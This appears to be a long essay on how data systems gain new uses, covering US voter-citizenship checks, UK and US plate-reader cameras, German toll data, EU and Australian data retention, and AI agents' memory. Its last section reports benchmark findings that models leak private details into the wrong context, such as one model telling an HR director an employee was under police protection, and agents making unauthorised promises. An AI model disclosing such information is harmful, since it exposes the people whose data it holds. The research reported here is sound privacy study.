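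These practical constraints limited new uses even where policy allowed them. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs SAVE, let Florida use the system to check registered voters, but the state needed an immigration identifier for each person it looked up.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give state and local election officials a way to verify the citizenship of voters. The department connected SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, to Social Security records and allowed searches by full or partial Social Security number. It also let officials submit many names at once, so a state could check its voter roll using a number created to record wages.

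When an election official submits a list of voters, the department forwards their details to the Social Security Administration. The Administration compares them with its own records and returns the results, with indicators of whether each person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the official supplied only part of a person's Social Security number and the Administration finds a match, it sends the department the full nine digits, which the department adds to its own records.

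The Administration had warned that its citizenship data was accurate for its own programmes but might be out of date if someone used it later for other purposes. People who become citizens do not have to tell the Administration, because the change would not necessarily affect their benefits. A naturalised citizen in Virginia, who belongs to one of the groups that sued over the new system, tried and failed to correct the record before the November 2025 elections. Texas officials required citizens who were misclassified in federal records to prove their citizenship, and cancelled some voter registrations.

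The government argued in its *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026) that SAVE never labels anyone a noncitizen. It said a search by Social Security number shows only that someone is a citizen, has died or needs to provide more information. On this view, the state was responsible for what happened to the Texas voters. According to the Associated Press (2026), several secretaries of state, who oversee elections in many states, said the overhaul had made SAVE more useful as one of several tools.

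On June 22, 2026, a district judge ruled against the government. She found that the department had no statutory authority for the new system, that the system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the decision to adopt it was arbitrary. On September 4, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal, partly because the government had raised its main arguments about the confidentiality of Social Security records only after losing.

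The Supreme Court overrode that refusal on September 25. Its order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) suspends the judgment until the appeal and any further Supreme Court review are over. Three justices dissented. Justice Jackson wrote that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government, in an opinion quoted in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), an article for a news site critical of the overhaul. The expanded system can operate for now, but the order does not finally settle whether it is lawful.

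Social Security data may also be put to another use. In a separate case about a different executive order, the Supreme Court described an instruction to the department to compile a "State Citizenship List" of adult citizens for each state. The lists would presumably be much harder to compile without Social Security data on people born in the country. States would not have to use them.

Tax records have so far had stronger protection. People give the Internal Revenue Service their addresses in order to pay tax, and since 1976 federal law has kept tax returns confidential unless a specific exception applies. In April 2025 the service agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which arrests and deports people. A district court blocked the arrangement that November, and an appeals court unanimously upheld the decision on September 8, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court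 Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). By then, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026), the policy had allowed the service to share thousands of addresses. This ruling too is preliminary. The judges found the arrangement likely unlawful, but their decision cannot undo the disclosure of addresses already shared.

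### Open legislation and gradual change

Koops reserves the term function creep for changes that people barely perceive, and by that standard police access to Eurodac is a weak example. Legislators named the change, argued about it for years and wrote conditions into the law. When a government has to legislate, judges also have a text to test. India's phone order failed because no law supported it, and the government had to legislate to bring private use back. AI providers don't face a comparable step, and Anthropic was able to let Claude carry what it learned in a project into other chats by changing a default.

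Public lawmaking offers less protection to people who cannot vote. Asylum seekers had no vote for the legislators who gave police access to their fingerprints, so the change was not necessarily fair to them even though it was made democratically.

Still, many new uses had good reasons and the support of elected officials. Social Security numbers on bank accounts make it harder to hide taxable interest. Since 2004, Americans without a driver's licence have been able to register to vote by giving the last four digits of their number. Restricting the number to its 1936 purpose would have prevented both this kind of registration and the citizenship checks that now put some voters' registrations at risk. Judging each use on its merits seems better than treating every departure from the original purpose as an abuse.

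Legislatures also voted on these uses one at a time and never voted on the system they produced together. Most of the steps after 1970 were public laws, and many were sensible. Congress never enacted a national identity number, and the 1973 report had advised against one, yet *The Story of the Social Security Number* describes the Social Security number as an unofficial national identifier.

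## How cameras installed for one purpose came to serve others

Legislators opened most identity systems to new uses one statute at a time, but cameras have often gained new uses less formally, because police can start searching footage that somebody else already records.

### New software and new searchers

Road cameras once produced tape that a person had to watch. Number-plate recognition software records each passing car as a line of text with its plate, the time and the place, and a computer can search millions of these lines for one car. The camera may not have changed. The new laboratory technique on Bornholm similarly drew new information from cigarette butts. An AI provider could also run a newer model over Ruth's old chats and find signs of illness that the earlier model missed.

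When towns share data from their license plate readers, more police forces can search it. Suppose 50 towns each run 20 readers, and officers can search only their own town's. If the towns pool their data, every officer can search records from 1,000 cameras instead of 20, without any town buying another camera. Forty-nine outside police forces can then look up where a resident has driven, and the resident has no vote over those forces.

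The two changes reinforce each other. A distant police force can search a shared table of license plates in seconds, but it would gain little from hours of raw video that somebody had to watch.

### London's congestion-charge cameras

London began charging drivers £5 to enter the city centre on 17 February 2003. Statewatch's *Surveillance role for traffic cameras* reported that 688 cameras checked number plates against payments. The stated purpose was to enforce the charge, but Statewatch also reported that the security service MI5 and the police had secretly helped develop the system since September 2001. If so, counter-terrorism was arguably a hidden purpose from the start.

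At first the police had to apply case by case for data from the cameras of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. The table shows how their access then grew.

| Date | What the Metropolitan Police could receive | Permitted use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Bulk plate data from the congestion-charge cameras | National security | Home Secretary |
| July 2011 | Plate data from the Low Emission Zone cameras | National security | Home Secretary |
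| January 2015 | A direct feed of plate data from both networks | Preventing and detecting crime | Mayor Boris Johnson |
| May 2022 | Images of vehicles and, after further assessments, data from newer cameras | Preventing and detecting crime | Mayor Sadiq Khan |

In 2004, Transport for London (TfL) and the police agreed that TfL would share congestion-charge camera data for national security purposes. But TfL thought it unreasonable to hand over the data until a cabinet minister certified that an exemption from data protection law was necessary, which took three more years. According to the Camden New Journal (2007), the Home Office promised that the police would not use the data against ordinary crime. In *Function Creep in London Congestion-Charge Cameras*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) bet that exceptions for routine policing would soon follow.

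The police had to report every year on how they used the data. The Metropolitan Police's *Second Annual Report to the Home Secretary* (2011) covers the year to July 2009 and describes only national security uses, though these included "general intelligence gathering". An audit found that only authorised people had access. The police submitted the report late, and most of the published version is blacked out, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. Still, the formal limit lasted more than seven years.

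Johnson lifted the limit, as he had promised in his 2012 manifesto on crime. TfL had no legal power to give the police a feed for ordinary crime, so he delegated to it a mayoral power to promote "social development" and directed TfL to use it. The Mayor of London's *MD1439 Delegation to Transport for London* estimates that an equivalent police network would have cost £32 million to build. It also reports that eight in ten people polled supported the change, but about half thought the police already had full access, so many Londoners evidently did not know about the limit.

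Khan's decision added photographs so officers could check misread plates against a vehicle's make and colour. It also covered future charging schemes, provided the police first showed that access to the cameras was necessary and proportionate. In August 2022 Siân Berry, a member of the London Assembly, began a legal challenge over the lack of public consultation (London Assembly, *Legal challenge over Met surveillance*, 2022).

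In 2021 TfL replaced equipment at more than 700 camera sites, and technical and governance problems cut the Metropolitan Police off from nearly all of TfL's cameras, which no objector had managed to do. Those cameras had supplied 75–80% of the force's plate reads in London. The Metropolitan Police's *DPIA relating to the re-integration of TfL data feeds* (2025), an assessment of the privacy risks, shows that the force was still preparing to reconnect in January 2025. It had temporarily regained access to some cameras for the late Queen's funeral and the King's coronation.

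The police also keep data longer than its original purpose requires. TfL deletes images of a vehicle within 21 days of confirming that the driver has paid or owes nothing. The police normally keep plate reads for 12 months, and longer if an investigation needs them. As a safeguard, they limit who can search the reads. About 80 specialists can search the full year, and about 220 other staff can search the latest 90 days. An officer who wants a search has to submit a form stating the reason, and a supervisor checks it. Auditors also look for unusual patterns.

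### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The city's Sustainability Department proposed the project, which was meant to save energy and improve parking and traffic management. The city had no surveillance ordinance at the time, so little beyond that stated purpose restricted other uses.

San Diego police took more than a year to realise that some 3,000 streetlights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, an immigrant-rights group that campaigned against the cameras. In 2018 officers began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. This is closer to Koops's idea of function creep than London's announced changes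 are, because traffic sensors became police cameras before most residents knew they could.

Protests followed, and Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the system turned off in September 2020, though he did not oppose police use. He said he had no choice because the council would not approve funds without legislation (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). Days earlier, the city had suggested putting the police in charge of the whole programme.

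In 2022, the council passed an ordinance requiring departments that want surveillance technology to consult the public, go before a privacy advisory board and then win the council's approval. In July 2023, before any technology had completed this process, the council narrowed the ordinance's definition of surveillance technology. It also gave departments until 2026 to submit equipment they already used, some of which they relied on daily.

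In August 2023 San Diego's council authorised the police to use cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights. Cities Today reported that the advisory board had recommended rejecting the plan. This time policing was the stated purpose. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025) required the department to name authorised users in writing and train them. 10News reported that, at a later review, the council voted six to two to keep the streetlight cameras and five to three to keep the plate readers.

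On 16 November 2026 San Diego City Council voted 7–0 to end its contract with Flock. A majority had voted to continue five months before, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a public radio report. Residents feared that the Trump administration would use the data in its immigration crackdown. Around the time councillors changed their minds, it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

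By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. The city arranged to have all data deleted except what police had already saved as evidence. The second system was for police use from the beginning, so the objection was more to misuse by individual officers and access by outsiders than to a change of purpose. The plate readers came from Flock Safety, whose business depends partly on letting agencies search each other's cameras.

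### The Flock network

Flock supplies license plate readers to police departments, towns and private customers across the United States, mainly for solving crimes such as car theft. Its customers decide which other agencies may search their data, and those that join its national lookup let all other members search it. An officer who runs a search must enter a reason, which the system logs. Lilly Irani, a computer scientist who campaigned against Flock's San Diego contract, said that the system, unlike a camera outside her garage, is "a national data-sharing network."

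Through that network, the cameras came to be used for immigration enforcement. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published an analysis of search logs that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs, which began in June 2024, contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police across the country had run for federal agencies or for reasons that suggested immigration enforcement. Individual officers decided whether to run each search, so a town's cameras could help with an immigration case without its council, or even its own police, having considered the request.

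Illinois law already prohibited sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. Flock responded by adding filters that reject a search if the officer's stated reason is prohibited by such a law. The filters depend on officers giving their real reason, since an officer can type "investigation" instead. In August 2025 the company also acknowledged running pilot programmes with the federal agencies Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and paused them.

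Many cities went further and ended their contracts with Flock. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, reported in July that the Los Angeles police had done so. By then the American Civil Liberties Union had counted more than 55 localities that had left within a year over concerns about federal immigration officials' access. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, counted 214 cities and counties that had left since 2021, including 90 in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The two counts cover different periods and come from opponents of the technology, but the August figure suggests that departures were accelerating sharply, and San Diego left after that.

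Flock has thousands of customers, so most of the network remains. Cities that cancel their contracts can also struggle to get the cameras removed. Plymouth cancelled its contract after the cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist. Feder (2026) reports in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month later the company still would not say when it would remove the hardware, so the police chief unplugged the cameras.

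### Germany's truck tolls

Germany has kept police from using a comparable system. Since 2005 it has charged heavy trucks by the distance they drive on its motorways, using devices in the vehicles and cameras on gantries above the road. The 2002 toll law reserved the data for tolling, but in 2003 a local court in Gummersbach allowed investigators looking for a stolen truck to obtain toll data under the general rules of criminal procedure.

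The first version of the law named the permitted purpose but left room to argue that another statute could override it. In 2004, before regular tolling began, Parliament ruled out that argument by adding a sentence that barred anyone from transferring, using or seizing the data under any other law. In 2006, a regional court in Magdeburg refused investigators access.

German interior ministers have tried to loosen the ban on police use of toll data. Wolfgang Schäuble called for access in serious criminal cases in late 2005. In 2013, federal police hunting a truck driver who had fired at other vehicles for years could not use the toll data, so they set up their own plate readers along motorways, which helped them catch him. During coalition talks later that year, the interior ministry under Hans-Peter Friedrich proposed opening the toll data to police, but the proposal failed. The toll law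 that replaced the original in 2011 kept the ban, and it was still in the law in 2024.

Without this protection, the police might have used the toll system to identify the gunman sooner, and another investigation may have no substitute for its records. But the police could still collect plate data under powers meant for policing, with limits suited to that purpose. They had to justify new cameras for a particular investigation instead of using the toll system's record of every truck's journeys.

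### Bans, votes and search logs

The German and Illinois bans both forbade particular uses, but access to the data worked very differently. German investigators had to get toll data from a single system, and a court could refuse them. In Illinois, thousands of officers elsewhere could search the data by typing in a reason, and nobody had to approve each search. To be effective, a legal ban probably needs someone who can refuse a request before the data is shared. But Germany is only one case, and a statutory ban can have loopholes, as Denmark's did.

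London also had a gatekeeper in TfL, which insisted on a ministerial certificate, and the national security limit then lasted for years. But the mayor could lift that limit using a general power, without asking Parliament to change the law. German ministers who wanted toll data needed a majority to amend the law, which gave opponents a chance to stop them.

Search logs gave the public much of its evidence of what officers were doing, though they did not prevent the immigration searches. The logs work best when someone outside the searching agency can read them. London's police also have records and auditors, but the report on the national security searches was so heavily redacted that it gave Londoners little to examine.

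San Diego's ordinance did not prevent the cameras' return either, but it required the council to keep deciding whether to have them, and councillors who had approved the system could change their votes when they learned more. The council controls only the city's own cameras. When San Diegans drive through a town that still uses Flock, that town's plate readers can record their plates, and agencies with access to its data can search for those plates.

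## How retained telephone and internet records reached more users

Phone and internet companies record who contacted whom, when and from where. These records, known as metadata or traffic and location data, leave out what people said but can still be revealing. If they show that Ruth called a diabetes clinic twice and that her phone was near the clinic a week later, someone could guess why without hearing the calls. Police mostly searched camera footage that others had already recorded, but governments went further with phone records and ordered companies to keep data they might otherwise have deleted.

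Creating such a store requires a strong reason, usually terrorism or other serious crime, because it is expensive and covers everyone. Once it exists, the next body that wants access has to justify only its own searches. A local council could hardly persuade a parliament to make every phone company keep two years of records to help it catch people dumping rubbish, but it can point out that the records already exist. The lists of permitted purposes and requesters can therefore grow through a series of modest-looking requests. Ordinary business practice can also create a store, as when an AI provider saves conversations that investigators later ask for.

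### The Data Retention Directive

After the 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombings, the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006. It required member states to make phone and internet companies keep traffic and location data about all their customers for six months to two years. The stated purpose was to investigate, detect and prosecute serious crime. Each country decided which crimes counted as serious and which authorities could access the data.

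The European Commission's 2011 evaluation found that eight countries had extended retention to all criminal offences, to crime prevention or to general grounds of security. Authorities in the 19 countries that supplied figures made more than two million requests a year in total, from fewer than 100 in Cyprus to over a million in Poland. Countries counted requests differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Where countries recorded the age of the data, about 70% of requests were for records no more than three months old, and about 90% were for records no more than six months old.

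### What the Court of Justice forbade and allowed

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice declared the Data Retention Directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. They also objected that it set no objective limits on access and didn't require a court or independent body to approve requests. Three later rulings shaped what national laws could do.

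| Ruling | What it forbade | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 | The directive itself | National retention laws were not directly at issue, and many stayed in force |
| *Tele2 and Watson*, 2016 | National laws requiring general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime | Targeted retention to fight serious crime, normally with independent approval before access |
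| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2020 | General retention of traffic and location data to fight even serious crime | General retention during a serious threat to national security; retention of all IP addresses to fight serious crime, and of customers' identities to fight any crime |
| *Hadopi*, 2024 | Combining IP addresses with other records to build a detailed picture of someone's life | Retention of all IP addresses to fight any crime, if companies keep them strictly separate from other data |

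An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. Hadopi was a French agency that sent warnings to people who shared copyrighted films and music online. Organisations representing the copyright holders collected IP addresses from file-sharing networks, and Hadopi obtained the matching names from internet companies. The 2024 judgment let the agency obtain names for the first two warnings without asking a court or independent body. Berthélémy and Lund (2026) explain in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention plans* that the Court was worried that suspects in online crime would otherwise systematically escape identification.

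In 18 years, the permitted uses of compulsory records had spread from serious crime to file sharing. But the 2006 directive had also covered whom people called and where they were, whereas *Hadopi* concerns IP addresses that companies keep apart from their other data. Keeping the data for the least serious purposes this narrow was better for privacy than opening the 2006 store to copyright enforcement would have been.

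### How far governments complied

Retention continued after the court struck down the directive, because the national laws that implemented it remained. In Britain, Parliament passed emergency legislation in July 2014, three months after the ruling, according to a UK government report on surveillance law. In Sweden, the phone company Tele2 stopped storing the data, and the regulator ordered it to resume. These disputes led to the 2016 judgment.

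Belgium has lost two retention laws since 2014, each after a ruling by the Court of Justice. Its third, from 2022, includes retention targeted at particular areas, which the Court permits, but Berthélémy and Lund say the government's criteria for choosing those areas cover almost the whole country. They also report that France and Denmark have in practice made national security retention permanent, though the 2020 judgment arguably allowed it only for exceptional periods. Berthélémy and Lund work for groups that campaign against retention, and Berthélémy's belongs to the same network as one of the organisations challenging the Belgian law. Still, both examples show how a government can satisfy the wording of an exception while keeping nearly everyone's data.

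Some scholars are less troubled by the Court's concessions. In Straub's collection *Privatsphäre* (2023), Maria Tzanou describes the 2020 judgment as a departure from the earlier prohibition, but suggests that it might be a less naïve approach to surveillance if the Court properly confines the exceptions. The Court now applies a kind of purpose limitation to storage by ranking purposes, with national security at the top and ordinary crime at the bottom, and allowing more intrusive retention for the more important ones.

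That ranking is awkward to apply. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, noted in September 2026 that companies may have to keep a separate set of data for each purpose, which adds opportunities for breaches and misuse. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he proposed extending the reasoning in *Hadopi* to all traffic and location data. Under his proposal, governments could require general retention if companies separated the categories of data so thoroughly that nobody could combine them to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

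Szpunar found that Belgium's law failed even this more permissive test. It required no real separation and let companies decide, in some circumstances, which data to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

Berthélémy and Lund object that retaining data interferes with people's rights whether or not anyone later looks at it, as the Court has repeatedly held. Relying on separation also has a practical weakness. After a change of law or policy, a country that keeps location records in separate compartments could remove the barriers and search records it would not have if it had never collected them.

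### New retention plans in the EU

The European Commission (2025) wants to replace differing national rules on retention. In a June roadmap, it announced an impact assessment to prepare for updating EU law. One of its complaints, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*, is that data protection rules often lead companies to delete data before the police ask for it.

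New EU data retention rules could cover more services than the 2006 directive did. According to TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025), the services under discussion include messaging apps, file sharing, cloud storage and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's IP address from the sites they visit. Some VPN providers attract customers by promising to keep no logs.

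The Commission's timetable has slipped. It had planned to finish its assessment by March 2026 and suggested that a proposal might follow by the end of June. In July, the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) reported that the assessment was still unpublished. Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans" in late November.

Germany is pursuing a narrower law. In June, the government introduced a bill that would make internet companies keep for three months a record of which customer had which IP address (Nicolas, 2026, *Bundesregierung*). Piratenpartei Deutschland, a small party, was still urging parliament to reject the bill on 16 November in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026). The party prefers "quick freeze", under which authorities order a company to preserve particular data once they have grounds for suspicion.

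### Australia's second way in

Australia's 2015 retention law required companies to keep metadata for two years, but shortened the list of bodies that could demand it without a warrant. Gizmodo Australia reported that the securities and competition regulators, both left off the list at first, lobbied for access before the bill passed and were likely to get it. The final list had 22 agencies.

Section 280(1)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 1997 made the list much less effective because it permits disclosure that is "required or authorised by or under law". A council investigating dumped rubbish could therefore use its own legal power to demand information and obtain the records from a phone company, even though it was not on the 2015 list.

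Communications Alliance (2019), the industry body for Australian telecoms companies, asked its members who was requesting data in this way. They had named about 60 unlisted bodies by November 2018 and another 27 by July 2019. Councils wanted the data to pursue people for traffic offences, illegal tree removal and unauthorised posters. Members also named coroners, environmental regulators, fisheries bodies and the animal charity RSPCA. The government had stated in its annual report that the number of agencies accessing the data fell from 63 to 20, but this count left out requests under the other statute.

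Some of these bodies had already been able to obtain metadata before 2015 and only switched to another legal power. The change was partly in what the companies had to keep and partly in the loss of safeguards. Requests under section 280 bypassed the retention regime's duties to consider privacy, keep records and report to Parliament, so the public could not see how many requests were made.

Who could get a record also depended on why the company kept it. The law barred parties to civil lawsuits from obtaining data that a company kept only to comply with the retention scheme. If the company also kept a record for its own business, litigants could obtain it for as long as the business reason lasted. Communications Alliance gave the example of a record that a company needs for six months but must keep for two years. Litigants cannot obtain it during the remaining 18 months. If the company keeps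 it for seven years for business reasons, litigants can seek it for all seven. Companies had to work out why they held each record before deciding whether they could release it, and some had merged their compliance and business records into one system.

Parliament's intelligence and security committee reviewed the scheme in 2020. Its chair, Hastie (2020), quoted its finding in *Parliamentary Speech* that a wide range of agencies could in practice obtain retained data after the two years had expired, if a company still held it. Digital Rights Watch, a civil liberties group, says the review counted 87 additional agencies that had gained access through the loophole. iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* reports that the committee invited these bodies to justify their access, but few replied and none convinced it.

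The committee recommended repealing section 280(1)(b) and making the 2015 list exclusive. *Metadata Retention* (2020), on the blog barnoldlaw, reproduces all 22 recommendations. They would also limit most police access to cases involving offences punishable by at least three years in prison or other serious offences. The committee found it "disconcerting" that thousands of officers could approve requests within their own agencies, but it declined to require warrants.

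The government replied in February 2023, and Information Age's *Government acts to finally reform metadata regime* reports that it fully accepted all but two of the recommendations. But the opposition politician Leeser (2026) complained that the government had spent nearly four years failing to advance its broader reform of surveillance law.

British law dealt with this problem more directly. According to the UK government's *Communications data code of practice*, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 abolished or amended other legal powers that had given access to communications data without adequate safeguards. A list of authorised users gives little protection unless the legislature also checks whether other laws allow access.

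### Three routes of expansion in Sweden

Counting purposes and requesters misses some ways surveillance can grow. On Verfassungsblog, Naarttijärvi describes three forms of growth. The first is function creep, by which he means extending a power to more people or matters. The second is the rollback of safeguards, such as the loosened limits on Sweden's cable tapping. The third is what he calls altered affordances, where new technology lets an old power reveal more.

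Swedish function creep began with a 1973 law that usually applied to no more than three people a year. It let the authorities tap the phones of foreigners whom they had ordered deported as suspected members of terrorist organisations but could not safely send home. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to other people but called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 parliament nevertheless gave the security service wider powers of preventive surveillance. The government cited the 1973 law as evidence that the new one was not a significant departure.

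A further law in 2012 let police and other law enforcement agencies collect past metadata, including phone locations, before they had opened an investigation into a particular crime. The information had to be especially important for preventing or detecting crimes with a possible sentence of two years or more, but no one had to be under suspicion, and agencies approved their own requests. This history fits Koops's definition of function creep better than the history of Eurodac does, because the government presented a change in kind as another ordinary step.

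Naarttijärvi uses phone metadata as an example of altered affordances. In the 1960s, Swedish police who recorded the numbers dialled from a landline learned whom that household called. Mobile phone metadata can also show where a person was from minute to minute. Naarttijärvi found that legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, that metadata was much less sensitive than the content of calls, until the judgments in *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2* made them reconsider.

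The 2007 law also shows how a safeguard can weaken. It originally required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit one of a list of serious crimes. An evaluation found this standard hard to meet, partly because evidence that strong would usually justify opening a criminal investigation anyway. In 2015 parliament replaced it with a "significant risk" test and set a lower threshold for people linked to organisations that posed such a risk. The complaint about the old standard was reasonable, but the standard had also kept the power narrow because it was hard to meet.

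### What investigators gained and courts changed

Police have a good argument for keeping some records, especially IP addresses. Internet companies often reassign addresses, so when someone commits a crime entirely online, a record of who had the address at the time may be the only lead. Quick freeze cannot recover a record the company has already deleted. Germany's bill deals with this problem without storing records of everyone's movements.

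The evidence for broader retention is weaker. The European Commission says that 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, but such evidence includes much more than retained metadata, so the figure cannot show how many cases would fail without compulsory storage. Australia's annual reports gave the number of requests for data but not the number of resulting arrests or convictions, which the government did report for phone taps. The 2020 review recommended recording, where practicable, whether the data had led to a charge or ruled someone out.

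The age of the requested data is also a reason to doubt the need for long retention periods. In Australia's 2016–17 figures, 79% of requests for existing data concerned records no more than three months old, and 94% concerned records no more than a year old. Older records may matter most in a few difficult cases, such as a murder that police discover late, but those cases have to justify storing everyone's data for a second year. The Australian committee kept the two-year period.

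The courts ended the EU-wide duty to retain data, established that metadata can be as revealing as content, and pushed governments towards independent approval of access. After *Tele2*, Sweden moved the power to approve metadata requests from the police to prosecutors, though Naarttijärvi doubts that prosecutors are independent enough. According to Naarttijärvi, European courts have so far been the main limit on governments' ambitions, but they tend to examine the safeguards rather than rule out the surveillance itself.

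These changes took years. The directive applied for eight years before the Court annulled it, and Sweden changed its approval rules only in 2019, more than two years after *Tele2*. Governments could also pass new laws faster than anyone could challenge them. Belgium's 2022 law is still awaiting the Court's judgment, 12 years after the ruling that brought down its first law.

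## How agents carry information from one task into another

Cross-context leakage occurs when an AI agent discloses, in one setting, information that belonged in another. This can happen without anyone wanting it to, whereas phone records, cameras and identity databases gained new uses because somebody wanted the data. For example, Ruth's assistant might write "diabetes clinic" in her work calendar even though no attacker has tricked it and no manager has asked about her health.

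### How a leak happens without an attacker

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three events that together leak information from one task into another. The agent's history contains something it could retrieve, a harmless request causes the system to retrieve it, and the model puts it into a reply where it doesn't belong. In the paper's example, an office assistant at a medical practice has kept notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. The system fetches the first patient's notes because the two cases are similar, and her details end up in the reply to the second patient even though no single step in the memory software failed.

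Memory software usually ranks notes by meaning, not by purpose, so searching the whole history creates more chances to find a close match from the wrong setting than searching only recent exchanges.

Summaries that combine separate conversations can also lead an assistant to state something that none of them contained. In one test case, the assistant had read two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, and condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant answered, "You will receive £20,000." A summary can also omit who told whom, which the model needs in order to judge whether it may repeat the information.

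The model can leave out information the system has retrieved, but developers train models to satisfy requests, and using more of the available information often looks more helpful.

### How well models choose what to share

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested the model's judgement separately from retrieval by putting a person's entire memory into the model's input. They used ten synthetic profiles with an average of 147 facts each, covering areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. Each profile had about 45 tasks, each with a recipient, such as a loan officer for a bank loan application. The model wrote the message, and a second model checked which facts it revealed.

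A person's income may be necessary for a loan application but inappropriate in a note to a landlord's neighbour, so each pair of fact and task needed its own label. Labelling up to 9,261 pairs per profile by hand would have been laborious, so Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label them while playing three characters drawn from privacy surveys: one who guards privacy strictly, one who is pragmatic about it and one who is unconcerned. They scored only the pairs on which all the answers agreed, so the benchmark leaves out the most debatable cases.

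The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, with five attempts at each task. The worst score was 69%, for the open model Qwen3 32B. This doesn't mean that 69% of its messages leaked something. If a fact has probability *p* of slipping out on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it slips out at least once in *n* attempts is

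$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fact has a 1% chance of leaking on each attempt, it has a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 attempts. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Part of this rise occurs because the measure is cumulative and can only go up as tasks are added. A cumulative measure still suits Ruth's case, because once her manager learns her diagnosis, leaving it out of the next ten messages doesn't undo the disclosure. GPT-5 also revealed different facts in response to identical prompts, so one clean answer is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

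Many of the errors came from identifying the relevant subject but not selecting the right facts within it. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it should have withheld. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve this, because they then tended to share everything or nothing.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on the same benchmark. The table combines some of those scores with the original ones.

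| Model | Model that made the labels | Violation rate | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | GPT-5 | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 46.3% |

The newer scores look much better, but they aren't directly comparable with the older ones. The original labels were never public, so Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make new ones, and GPT-5.5 was then scored against its own labels. Some of these are odd. For example, under the new labels it is necessary for an employee to tell a performance review committee that she has had no absences "since becoming sober".

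Tamber and colleagues also built their own test, in which human annotators marked what counted as a leak. GPT-5.5 leaked information in 23.3% of the scenarios, and in 14.5% when its instructions stressed privacy. In one scenario, a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to give a human resources director only the high-level reason for an employee's absence, but the model wrote that the employee was in a safehouse under police protection. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the researchers kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked. Still, the gap between 2.6% and 23.3% for the same model suggests that a low leak rate on a single benchmark is weak evidence that a model handles personal information well.

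### What changes as a memory grows

Mireshghallah and colleagues gave each model a finished memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied whether the same request becomes riskier as an agent's history grows. They ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Mistakes accumulated, but they did so even for an agent with no memory, because Enron was heading for collapse and its mail was becoming more sensitive. Counting mistakes over time therefore isn't enough to tell whether a longer history makes a request riskier.

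The researchers therefore kept the requests fixed and varied only the memory. After every 200 messages in a stream, they tested the agent on the same 40 requests, using a read-only copy of its memory so that it could not save them. They also ran each request on the same model with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if an AI judge found the reply with memory unsafe and the reply without it safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. Violations included unauthorised promises and outdated facts as well as leaks.

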